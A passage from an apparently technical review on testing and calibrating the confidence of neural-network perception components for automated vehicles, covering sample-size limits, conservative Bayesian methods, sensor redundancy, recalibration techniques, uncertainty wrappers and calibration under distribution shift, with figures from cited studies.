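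A correlation this high is plausible. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a pedestrian-tracking benchmark in which the best of four trackers missed 24% of appearances and lost 22% of the people for most of the time. If misses were independent from frame to frame, hardly anyone would be lost for that long. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) handles such runs of errors by adding a second unknown to the statistics, the probability of a failure right after another failure.

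If one label in a hundred is wrong, a flawless component will appear to make about 30 errors in 2,995 samples. Reviewers can recheck those 30 quickly, but they also need to check samples where the label and the output agree, because both may be wrong in the same way. This is quite likely when labellers start from boxes proposed by a similar network. To show that the label and output are both wrong in fewer than one in a thousand of the samples where they agree, reviewers would have to check 2,995 of those samples carefully and find no errors.

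When a monitor intervenes, the correct label may not be observable. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. Their statistics don't include the uncertainty this reconstruction adds.

### The classic limits, and how far direct testing reaches

Safety engineers faced this problem long before they worked with neural networks. In 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and a single failure would be only weak evidence of the failure rate.

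Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

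A score of 0.9999 per frame falls far short of those aviation targets. At ten frames a second, a component with that accuracy and independent errors would make at least one error in 97% of driving hours. But a single wrong frame seldom causes a crash. *The missing link* therefore splits the allowed crash rate into how often a dangerous driving situation arises and how often the component then makes the sequence of errors that would cause a crash. If the situation is rare, the limit on the component can be looser, and testing it requires fewer samples.

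Faster computers have helped less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing, but doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output was right. For a camera network, labelling a million images reliably is much harder than running the network on them.

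They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, since what testing can show depends on the system and the budget. With that caveat, a rough guide for a perception component would be:

- 0.99 is within reach in dozens of slices, at a few hundred to 2,000 independent objects each.
- 0.999 is realistic in a handful of slices chosen for their danger, with 3,000 to 17,000 independent objects each and a second look at the labels.
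- 0.9999 might be possible once for the whole operational design domain, if the developer has a large fleet and can get labelling errors below one in 10,000, which is a lot to ask.
- 0.99999 takes at least 300,000 independent objects with almost perfect labels. Direct testing is probably not a credible route to it.

Retraining the network also resets the count of test samples to zero. The developer can run the new version on the old images, which is much cheaper than driving the miles again, but those images are no longer a valid test once the developer has tuned the network to them.

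### Capping the score

The simplest response is to cap the component's reported confidence at the level the tests support. If a test finds two errors in 3,000 independent samples, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.0021, so the developer caps the score at 0.9979. When the score is the probability that an obstacle is present, it also needs a floor, because a mistaken score of 0.0001 can cancel a correct radar warning.

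Under the rule described earlier, a system whose failures are 10,000 times as bad as its fallback acts only when its confidence is above 0.9999, so a cap of 0.999 would stop it from ever acting. Without the cap, however, the vehicle was acting on a number that nobody had shown to be true. The designers therefore have to find a less disruptive fallback, better evidence or another source of information.

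Capping each sensor's confidence does not cap the fused result. Starting from even odds, two sensor probabilities of 0.999 combine to 0.999999 if the software assumes the sensors are independent. Unless someone has tested that assumption, the fused probability needs its own cap. Capping creates ties, as binning does, so a gate should use the original score.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a component before the final test, and Bayesian statistics can use that knowledge. But Bayesian methods normally require a complete prior distribution, and when the data contain few or no errors, the answer depends heavily on the shape of that distribution. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for a target error rate ε, the probability θ that the component meets it, and a lower bound on the error rate. Their method then uses the prior that fits these statements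 and gives the least confidence in the result.

After n samples without an error, the confidence that the error rate is at most p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the target is one error in 10,000 and the claim to be shown is one in 1,000, with 95% confidence:

| Prior belief that the component meets the target | Error-free samples needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
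| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

A strong prior belief that the component meets the target reduces the required 2,995 samples by more than two thirds, while a 50% prior belief increases them by a few hundred. No amount of error-free testing supports a claim stricter than the target.

It is hard to see what would justify a 90% belief that a neural network meets its target. Zhao and colleagues have in mind vehicles with simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. Another possible basis is the developer's record. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini say that an assessor who knows only that all n of a developer's projects succeeded should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a 90% belief would require eight earlier components of the same kind, all confirmed to have met the same target.

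The method also requires many more samples once an error occurs. With the 90% belief and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the value that Zhao and colleagues use for whole vehicles, a single error raises the requirement from 830 samples to about 28,400, whereas the exact binomial bound needs only 4,742. Under the worst-case prior, a good component is almost perfect, so any error is strong evidence that this component is not a good one. Raising the floor to one error in 100,000 lowers the requirement to about 5,400 samples, and such a floor is easy to defend for perception. Salako and Muhammad cite repeated evaluations in which even the best pedestrian detectors kept making errors.

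They also show that the assessor needs to know what kind of errors occurred. If the log separates false alarms from missed hazards and the assessor sets no floor for each, one error can reduce the confidence to zero, and later successes cannot restore it. If the log records only "failure", the resulting confidence is higher, which they consider dangerously optimistic.

Assessors can use the same statistics to carry evidence over to a retrained version. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough to claim a vehicle is as safe as a human driver, given a strong prior belief. If the assessor is 99% sure that an updated version is no worse, that version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original version did. The old evidence may therefore be of little use for a component whose behaviour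 can change unpredictably with retraining.

### Importance sampling and models of the tail

Importance sampling tests difficult conditions more often than they occur on the road, then weights the results to correct for the difference. Suppose all of a component's errors occur when a low sun is behind the pedestrian, and 1% of its outputs come from that condition. The overall error rate is then at most 0.1% if the error rate in low sun is at most 10%, and 29 error-free samples in low sun are enough to show that.

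The reduction from 2,995 samples to 29 depends entirely on assuming that errors occur only in low sun and that low sun accounts for 1% of outputs. If it accounts for 3%, the same test allows an error rate of 0.003. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulation models. For calibration, the simulator has to reproduce the component's scores as well as its errors, and a network's confidence may well differ between rendered and real images.

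Extreme-value models use near misses instead. The engineer fits a curve to the largest errors in the data and extrapolates to larger errors that have not yet occurred. This requires an error that varies in size, such as the distance between the estimated and true positions of a stop sign. Suppose 1% of position errors exceed 0.6 metres and the engineer wants to estimate how many exceed 1.2 metres. The generalised Pareto distribution, the standard curve for this purpose, with a scale of 0.1 metres, gives about 1 in 40,000 if the shape parameter is 0 and about 1 in 5,000 if it is 0.2. The engineer can hardly distinguish the two shapes from a few dozen large errors.

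Littlewood and Strigini raise a deeper objection in their 1993 paper. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under growing stress, so engineers can't rely on continuity as they would with a steel beam. When a reflection makes a detector place a sign ten metres from its true position, the error has a different cause from the detector's usual 20-centimetre errors. Tail models therefore seem reasonable for measurement noise but unreliable for confusions like this one.

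### Redundancy and the burden of proving independence

If a camera and a radar are each wrong once in a thousand cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong at the same time in one case in a million. Showing each rate takes 2,995 samples, while showing the joint rate directly would take about three million. Bloomfield and colleagues give a similar example in which five independent sensors, each with precision and recall of 0.9, reach 0.991 by majority vote.

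All of the gain depends on the camera and the radar failing independently. If they don't, both could be wrong as often as once in a thousand cases. Butler and Finelli show that the problem is general. A system that fails when two channels fail together can't be more reliable than the joint failure rate allows, and measuring that rate takes as long as testing the whole system. They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say this is partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Heavy rain or an object missing from all the training sets could likewise make the sensors fail together.

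Testing the radar only on cases where the camera was wrong saves effort if those cases can be found easily, by a method that doesn't favour the ones where the radar works. If the radar was right in all of 299 such cases, then with 95% confidence it fails in at most 1% of them. For a camera that errs once in a thousand outputs, this gives a joint error rate of at most one in 100,000. But that camera has to produce about 299,000 outputs to make 299 errors, and a direct test of the joint rate requires almost exactly the same number.

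The remaining support for independence is an argument from design, for instance that radar doesn't depend on daylight. Even a good argument of this kind limits how low an error rate can be claimed. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the sensors would then fail together once in a thousand cases, the expected joint error rate is at least one in 100,000, ten times the rate calculated by assuming independence. The chance that the argument is wrong may be higher than 1%, given that Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities as "so often wrong".

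## Correcting confidence scores after training

When tests show that a component is overconfident, the easiest remedy is to adjust its scores without changing the network. Post-hoc recalibration does this with a function fitted on held-out data. Lane explains that the function would ideally invert the component's calibration curve. If outputs with a score of 0.97 are correct 86% of the time, it would turn 0.97 into 0.86.

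### The procedure

1. Collect labelled data that the network has not trained on and that represent the intended operating conditions. Divide them into a fitting set and a test set. With video, put each drive entirely in one set, so that the same pedestrian doesn't appear in both.
2. Run the final network on the fitting set, at the numerical precision it will use in the vehicle, and record the logits and the correct labels.
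3. Fit the correction.
4. Freeze the correction and treat it as part of the component, under the same version control.
5. Measure calibration on the test set with and without the correction, overall and in each important slice.

A developer who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on the test set has in effect used that set for fitting, and needs a third set to measure the final result. A developer who retrains the network has to start again from step 2.

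Guo and colleagues say that developers can fit the correction on the same data they used to choose the training settings. A fresh set is safer. Because the developer chose settings that did well on the earlier data, the network is probably slightly more accurate on that data than on new data, and the correction may be too weak.

### The methods

In this table, z is a logit, s is a raw score, q is the corrected score and K is the number of classes. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability.

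| Method | Correction | Fitted numbers | Data needed | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | q = softmax(z / T) | 1 | Little | Keeps the predicted class; can reorder images if K > 2 |
| Platt scaling | q = σ(a·z + b) | 2 | Little | None if a > 0 |
| Beta calibration | q = σ(a·ln s − b·ln(1 − s) + c) | 3 | Little | None if a and b are positive |
| Vector scaling | q = softmax(wₖ·zₖ + bₖ for each class k) | 2K | Enough of every class | Can change the predicted class |
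| Histogram binning | q = share correct in the bin containing s | 1 per bin | Hundreds of outputs per bin | Creates ties; can reverse two bins |
| Isotonic regression | q = best-fitting step function of s that never falls | Depends on the data | Thousands of outputs | Creates ties but no reversals |

Platt scaling, beta calibration and the two step methods were designed for yes-or-no questions. A developer can use them to estimate the probability that the output is correct, based on the top score (or its log-odds in place of z), which leaves the predicted class unchanged. A developer can also correct each class's score separately and rescale the results to add up to 1. Guo and colleagues found that binning methods used this second way tend to change predicted classes and reduce accuracy.

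If the 200 highest-scoring outputs in the fitting set are all correct, histogram binning and isotonic regression can both turn later scores in that range into exactly 1. Software that fuses the score with radar data would then treat it as infinite log-odds, which no finite radar evidence could override. The corrected score therefore needs a cap, since 200 error-free samples support a score of only about 0.985 with 95% confidence.

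### Temperature scaling on one output

Suppose a network gives an image logits of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for background. Dividing the logits by different temperatures gives these scores:

| Temperature | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 1 (no correction) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

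Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 makes the confidence scores more even across classes, and dividing by a temperature below 1 concentrates them on the top class. If "pedestrian" has the highest score, it stays highest at any temperature, because dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change which is largest.

The developer finds T by minimising the cross-entropy on the fitting set. At the minimum, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit weighted by the scores. For this image, the weighted average at temperature 1 is 4 × 0.94 + 1 × 0.05, or about 3.8. If images with these logits show a pedestrian 74% of the time and a cyclist 16% of the time, the average logit of the true class is 3.1, which matches the weighted average at temperature 2.

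### Why the simplest method often wins

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classifiers, though not beta calibration. These are some of their ECE results, in percent:

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 6.48 | 2.35 |
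| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| ResNet-50, car models | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 1.74 | 4.29 |
| Small text network, Reuters news | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.75 | 1.15 |

Vector scaling used a separate multiplier for each class, but the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so it found almost the same solution as temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which also mixes the logits of different classes, raised the ResNet's error on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. It overfitted because it had to fit 10,100 parameters from 5,000 images.

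The Reuters network was already well calibrated, and most corrections made it slightly worse. A developer should therefore measure a network's calibration first and correct it only if the network is miscalibrated. These figures were calculated with 15 bins, and Kumar and colleagues showed that binning can understate the error left after scaling.

Temperature scaling also takes little compute. Guo and colleagues fitted it in a fraction of a second, and in operation it adds only a multiplication by a constant.

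### What a correction cannot repair

A single temperature can't correct errors in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the component's outputs scored 0.60 are correct 70% of the time and those scored 0.95 are correct 85% of the time. If there are two classes and equal numbers of outputs at each score, the best temperature is about 1.6. It lowers 0.95 to 0.87, which is close to the actual 85%, but it also lowers 0.60 to 0.56, which is further from the actual 70%. Platt scaling can correct both because it also adds a constant, b, to all the log-odds (here a is 0.35 and b is 0.71).

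None of the methods in the table can distinguish two inputs with the same logits. At temperature 2, every image with logits 4, 1 and 0 gets a confidence score of 0.74, whether it shows a scene by day or at night. A corrected component can therefore still be overconfident at night, like the earlier detector whose day and night errors cancelled out.

Separate calibration temperatures for day and night would solve this problem if the vehicle could tell which one applies and the developer had enough data for both. Some corrections for object detectors use the same idea, varying with the size and position of the bounding box.

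A correction also reflects only the conditions in its fitting set. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, fitting and test data come from the same distribution. A temperature parameter fitted on data from dry roads contains no information about snow, so the developer has to test it separately on snowy roads.

### Which labels the correction should match

The fitting set usually has one label per example, even where people disagree. Dogah's July 2026 study, mentioned earlier, compared fitting to single labels with fitting to the distribution of human answers. It covered three image classifiers, and three language models on each of two sets of sentence pairs, for nine combinations. Each sentence pair came with answers from 100 people.

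He fitted the single-label temperature by minimising cross-entropy. For the other temperature, he minimised the Brier score against the human answers in half of the test data, and he compared the two on the other half. He repeated everything with three random seeds and did the same for isotonic regression. The table gives the amount by which the single-label fit's Brier score was worse:

| Data | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
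|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 0.002–0.003 | 0.002–0.003 |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.045–0.053 | 0.054–0.069 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.074–0.134 | 0.101–0.136 |

Matching the human answers required a temperature about 1.3 times as high for the photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for the sentences. The gap was positive in all nine combinations. Its size is more informative than its sign, which means little by itself because the second temperature was chosen to minimise the same score used for the comparison.

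Dogah also reports that the gap grew with model size on the photographs and the first set of sentences. The evidence is weak because the largest model was right only 53% of the time on those sentences, compared with 75% for the smallest. Its larger gap may therefore reflect poor accuracy rather than size.

Fitting to the human distribution can also worsen calibration against the majority label. For the smallest language model on the first set, it raised the ECE against that label from 0.091 to 0.130. A developer therefore has to decide what the score means. A pedestrian is either on the road or not, so the share of labellers who see one is not the right probability. When labellers disagree about a distant shape, it is better to use later frames or another sensor to establish whether it was a pedestrian, and fit the correction to that.

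### Changing the training instead

Label smoothing and focal loss reduce overconfidence during training, by changing the target or the loss:

- **Label smoothing** replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.05, the targets are 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others, so the network gains nothing by pushing its score to 1.
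- **Focal loss** multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the score for the true class. With γ = 2, the loss shrinks to 25% of its usual value when p is 0.5 and to 1% when p is 0.9, so the network has little incentive to raise scores that are already high.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, an October 2026 paper, tested both against a new method, early uncertainty anchoring. They had noticed that calibration was best at an early stage of training, after which accuracy improved only a little and overconfidence grew. Their method works as follows:

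1. Train normally until the early stage at which calibration on validation data is best, and keep a frozen copy of the network.
2. Record the frozen network's scores for every training example.
3. Compute a typical feature vector for each class from the frozen network, and turn each example's similarity to these vectors into a second set of scores.
4. Train the final network with the usual cross-entropy plus two penalties, one for departing from each set of recorded scores.

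These are their results for a ResNet-50, averaged over three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

| Training | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, Tiny-ImageNet | Accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.36% | 9.19% | 5.54% | 64.5% |
| Label smoothing | 3.74% | 3.96% | 3.78% | 63.6% |
| Focal loss | 1.81% | 1.77% | 1.57% | 62.9% |
| Early anchoring | 0.54% | 1.28% | 1.38% | 65.3% |

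Label smoothing and focal loss add almost no computation, but both lost some accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, and label smoothing made calibration slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Early anchoring kept its accuracy, but its calibration gains depend on the choice of frozen network. With a frozen network from late in training, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was 6.24% instead of 1.28%.

Xie and colleagues do not list temperature scaling among their baselines, which is a serious gap. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used it to get an average calibration error of 1.26% by fitting one number to a finished network. The comparison is rough because the networks and the number of bins differ, but it gives little reason to retrain a network just to lower this error. If the pseudocode is taken literally, early anchoring also needs 60 epochs (passes through the training data) before a full run of 200, or 30% more training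 on CIFAR. Retraining produces a new network, so the developer must repeat the accuracy and ranking tests.

### Deep ensembles

The networks in a deep ensemble start training from different random values, so they can disagree about an image. If five networks give scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30 that a shape is a pedestrian, the average is 0.72. Their disagreement lowers the score for this specific image, which no function of one network's score can do. This is probably why the ensemble Rabanser and Papernot tested improved the ranking, while temperature scaling hardly improved it.

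An ensemble of five networks requires roughly five times as much training and, unless the networks share layers, five times as much computation in the vehicle for every frame. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) also object in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* that ensembles generally offer no statistical guarantee. Five networks trained on data without scooter riders may all make the same mistake with high confidence, and the averaged score needs its own calibration test.

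Distillation trains a single network to imitate the ensemble, so only one network has to run in operation. In tests by Xie and colleagues with two networks as teachers, distillation lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 only from 9.19% to 7.51%, and raised it on Tiny-ImageNet from 5.54% to 6.04%.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The methods so far rely on the network's own outputs. But a car may also have information about rain, a dirty lens or a low sun. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced a separate model that uses this information and treats the network as a black box. Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, have developed it since.

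Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built one for a traffic-sign classifier in these steps:

1. List quality factors that could cause errors, such as rain, darkness, haze, dirt on the lens and motion blur.
2. Train a decision tree to split the inputs by these factors into groups with different error rates.
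3. Run separate, representative calibration data through the tree, and merge groups until each has at least 200 samples.
4. For each group, compute an upper limit on the error rate at 99.9% confidence.

In operation, the wrapper finds the group for the current input and outputs that group's limit as the estimated chance of error. A full wrapper also checks whether the vehicle is within the intended scope, for instance by comparing its GPS position with the permitted region. Groß and colleagues left this check out of their test.

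The limit is deliberately pessimistic. A group with 4 errors in 1,000 independent samples has an observed error rate of 0.4% but a limit of about 1.5%. A group with no errors in 200 samples has a limit of 3.4%, so the size of the groups determines the highest confidence the wrapper can report.

The test used images of German traffic signs, with simulated weather and lens defects based on historical weather records. The classifier was wrong on 7.9% of the images. The wrapper's Brier score had a reliability term of 0.00094, of which only 0.000007 was due to overconfidence. But the wrapper's resolution was 0.0075 out of a possible 0.0726, so it did little to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones.

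Groß and colleagues then let the classifier take a majority vote over successive images of the same sign, up to ten, which cut the average error rate to 5.6%. They compared several ways to estimate the chance that the vote was wrong:

| Estimate | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the error estimates of all images | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
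| Take the highest estimate | 0.0588 | below 0.000001 |
| Wrapper that also considers earlier images | 0.0356 | 0.0000 |

Multiplying the error estimates for successive images assumes that the errors are independent, and the resulting overconfidence shows how wrong that assumption can be. The last wrapper adds factors such as the share of images that agree with the vote. Its lowest error limit was 0.72%, which it gave for 66% of cases. Establishing a limit that low at 99.9% confidence requires at least 956 independent samples, even if none is wrong.

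The guarantee assumes that those samples are independent, but the calibration data consisted of ten-image series, and Groß and colleagues stress that errors within a series are strongly dependent. A group of 200 samples could come from as few as 20 series, so the 99.9% is probably too optimistic for small groups.

A wrapper has several advantages for a safety case. It works with a network whose internals the developer can't change or inspect, an expert can read its decision tree, and following one path through the tree takes very little computing time. According to Gerber and colleagues, an earlier comparison found wrappers more useful than deep ensembles in imperfect conditions, such as when training data were scarce. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) also found wrappers more reliable than conformal prediction for estimating the chance of error, which conformal prediction was not designed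 to do.

One drawback is that the groups have sharp boundaries, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres can get a very different estimate from one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried to smooth these transitions for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator, using about 400,000 samples for calibration and as many for evaluation. Averaging many trees improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.122 to 0.119, while the other smoothing methods worsened it to between 0.136 and 0.163.

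They also report that smoothing greatly increased overconfidence, but this may come partly from how they measured it. For the smoothest method, the reliability term makes up almost all of the Brier score. The formula gives this result when almost every output has a different score and so forms its own group. Binning similar scores first would have given a fairer comparison.

Finding and measuring the quality factors also takes work. Kläs noted in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) that existing measures of data quality mostly did not apply to images. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), each model for classifying blood cells needed its own factors because the models' errors had different causes. In a vehicle, a rain sensor or an additional network has to detect each factor, and the limits hold only if those detectors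 work as well on the road as they did when the developer collected the calibration data.

A wrapper gives the same estimate to every input in a group. Unless visibility is one of the quality factors, two pedestrians at the same distance in the same rain get the same estimate, even if one wears a reflective jacket and the other is half hidden behind a bin. The network's own score may well distinguish them, so a developer could try adding the recalibrated score to the tree as another factor.

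## Testing calibration when operating conditions change

A calibration result describes a component on one mix of inputs. At a given score s, the share of correct outputs is an average over all the inputs x that get this score:

P(correct | s) = Σ P(correct | x) · P(x | s)

If the proportions of different inputs change on the road, this average changes while the score stays the same. The earlier detector that gives every output a score of 0.9 is correct 95% of the time by day and 70% of the time at night. It is calibrated for a fleet that does 20% of its driving at night, but it is correct only 80% of the time for a fleet that does 60%. New kinds of input can make calibration even worse, because the component could score them all at 0.9 and get every one wrong. An engineer therefore cannot infer calibration on one distribution from calibration on another without knowing what has changed and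 what has stayed the same.

### What can change

In the night-driving example, dark images become more common, but any particular image is as likely to show a pedestrian as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and a developer can correct for it by giving more weight to the night images when fitting the scores.

Class frequencies can also change. Suppose a pedestrian detector moves from city streets, where 20% of the image regions it examines contain a pedestrian, to a motorway, where 1% do. If pedestrians and backgrounds each look the same in both places, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. With π for the old frequency and π′ for the new one,

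new odds = s / (1 − s) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

A calibrated city score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. On the motorway, the odds fall to 0.36, a probability of 27%. The developer can estimate π′ without labels. If the detector reports a pedestrian in 90% of the regions that contain one and 5% of those that don't, and it reports pedestrians in 5.85% of motorway regions, then π′ = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%. This estimate is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate is really 5.5% on the motorway, the same calculation gives 0.4%.

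The relation between input and label can also change, which is called concept shift. For example, a model that predicts whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out may be used in a city where people look the same but cross on red far more often. The developer needs new labels, because unlabelled images don't show this difference and so can't be used to correct for it. Dogah's comparison of single labels with the full range of human answers is similar, because the sentences stayed the same and only the definition of a correct probability changed.

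Real conditions combine all of these changes. Fog alters the images, leaves fewer people on the pavements, and hides some of those who are there, so an image of an apparently clear road is more likely to contain a pedestrian.

### The experiment of 2019

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of confidence methods under distribution shift. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, making 80 shifted versions of each test set. They fitted temperature scaling on clean data only. In a third test, they predicted advertisement clicks and replaced a growing share of the input categories with random ones.

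The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over the shifted versions. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile. "Dropout" averages the network's outputs over many passes, each with random parts of the network switched off.

| Test | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
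| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

When the shift was mild, the methods had similarly small errors. As it grew, temperature scaling did worse than the ensemble, although on images it was still better than no correction. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shifts, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

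The advertisement data are a reason not to treat this as a general law. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* reports that temperature scaling made calibration worse there, and that the ensemble's ECE was no better than the uncorrected network's, even though the ensemble had the better Brier score at most levels of shift.

Ensembles can also be overconfident when the right answer isn't among the classes they know. In a test on DNA sequences, the classifiers knew ten classes of bacteria, and the test data also included 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions with confidence of 0.9 or above were correct.

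### Whether newer and larger models hold up better

Minderer and colleagues repeated the corruption test in a 2021 study of 180 image classifiers. Calibration still got worse as corruption increased, but more slowly for two designs without convolutions, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images and better calibrated under strong corruption. Increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration.

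They also asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more when a system can decline to answer. One model had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model performed better at every rejection rate up to 70%. This is fair evidence against choosing a network by its calibration alone, but the accuracy advantage was about nine times as large as the calibration advantage. Under strong shift, calibration gaps can grow to tens of points, and the result could be different.

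In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found that newer models can be more accurate than older ones but less well calibrated. On clean ImageNet images, the newer ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate but underconfident, with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. The newer models' ECE fell as corruption increased, because shift raises confidence relative to accuracy and so offset part of their underconfidence.

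Temperature scaling on clean data removes that margin. It reduced ConvNeXt's clean ECE to 0.016, but it raised the ECE of EVA, another new model, by 0.018 at the second-highest severity and by 0.034 at the highest, compared with the unscaled scores. A developer who corrects an underconfident network therefore gets fewer needless fallbacks in good weather but loses some protection in bad weather. The results may not carry over to a specialised camera task. On four sets of medical images, older and newer convolutional networks were both better calibrated than transformers.

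Natural changes are a better guide than artificial corruptions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the test images came from other places, scanners or populations. Classifiers that started from a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. This is compatible with Minderer and colleagues' result, because some broad pretraining may help even if more doesn't. Ensembles also improved calibration, and the best results came from ensembles of classifiers built on foundation models, with each network calibrated before averaging. Methods designed for shift did not necessarily beat simpler ones, and improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data.

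### Satellite images under cloud

Foundation models did much worse in an August 2026 study of satellite and aerial images by Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They took 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, left them unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities. Average accuracy over four datasets fell as follows:

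| Corruption | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Low accuracy under full cloud is unavoidable, but almost every model also became overconfident. If the confidence scores had fallen to about 0.15 as well, a system could have rejected nearly every output. At cloud severity 3, the encoders pretrained on satellite images had an average ECE of 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images left it at 0.403. For encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, the same scaling changed the ECE from 0.241 to 0.251.

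Another remedy, an ensemble of five classifiers on the same encoder, helped somewhat at severity 3, but for one encoder it raised the ECE by 0.027 at severity 5. A Gaussian process, a type of classifier that outputs a spread of possible answers, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

The ranking of outputs by confidence failed along with calibration. Rejecting the least confident 10% of outputs improved accuracy on clean images but not on severely corrupted ones. A gate that needs only a good ranking can therefore also fail under shift.

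Lehmann and colleagues also ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and at cloud severity 3. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Minderer and colleagues had found that the architectures best calibrated on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on shifted versions of it. The results may differ because Minderer and colleagues compared several generations of models, whereas most of these encoders had similar ECE on clean images. The 0.07 is imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but a buyer can't rely on calibration on clean images to choose between similar components.

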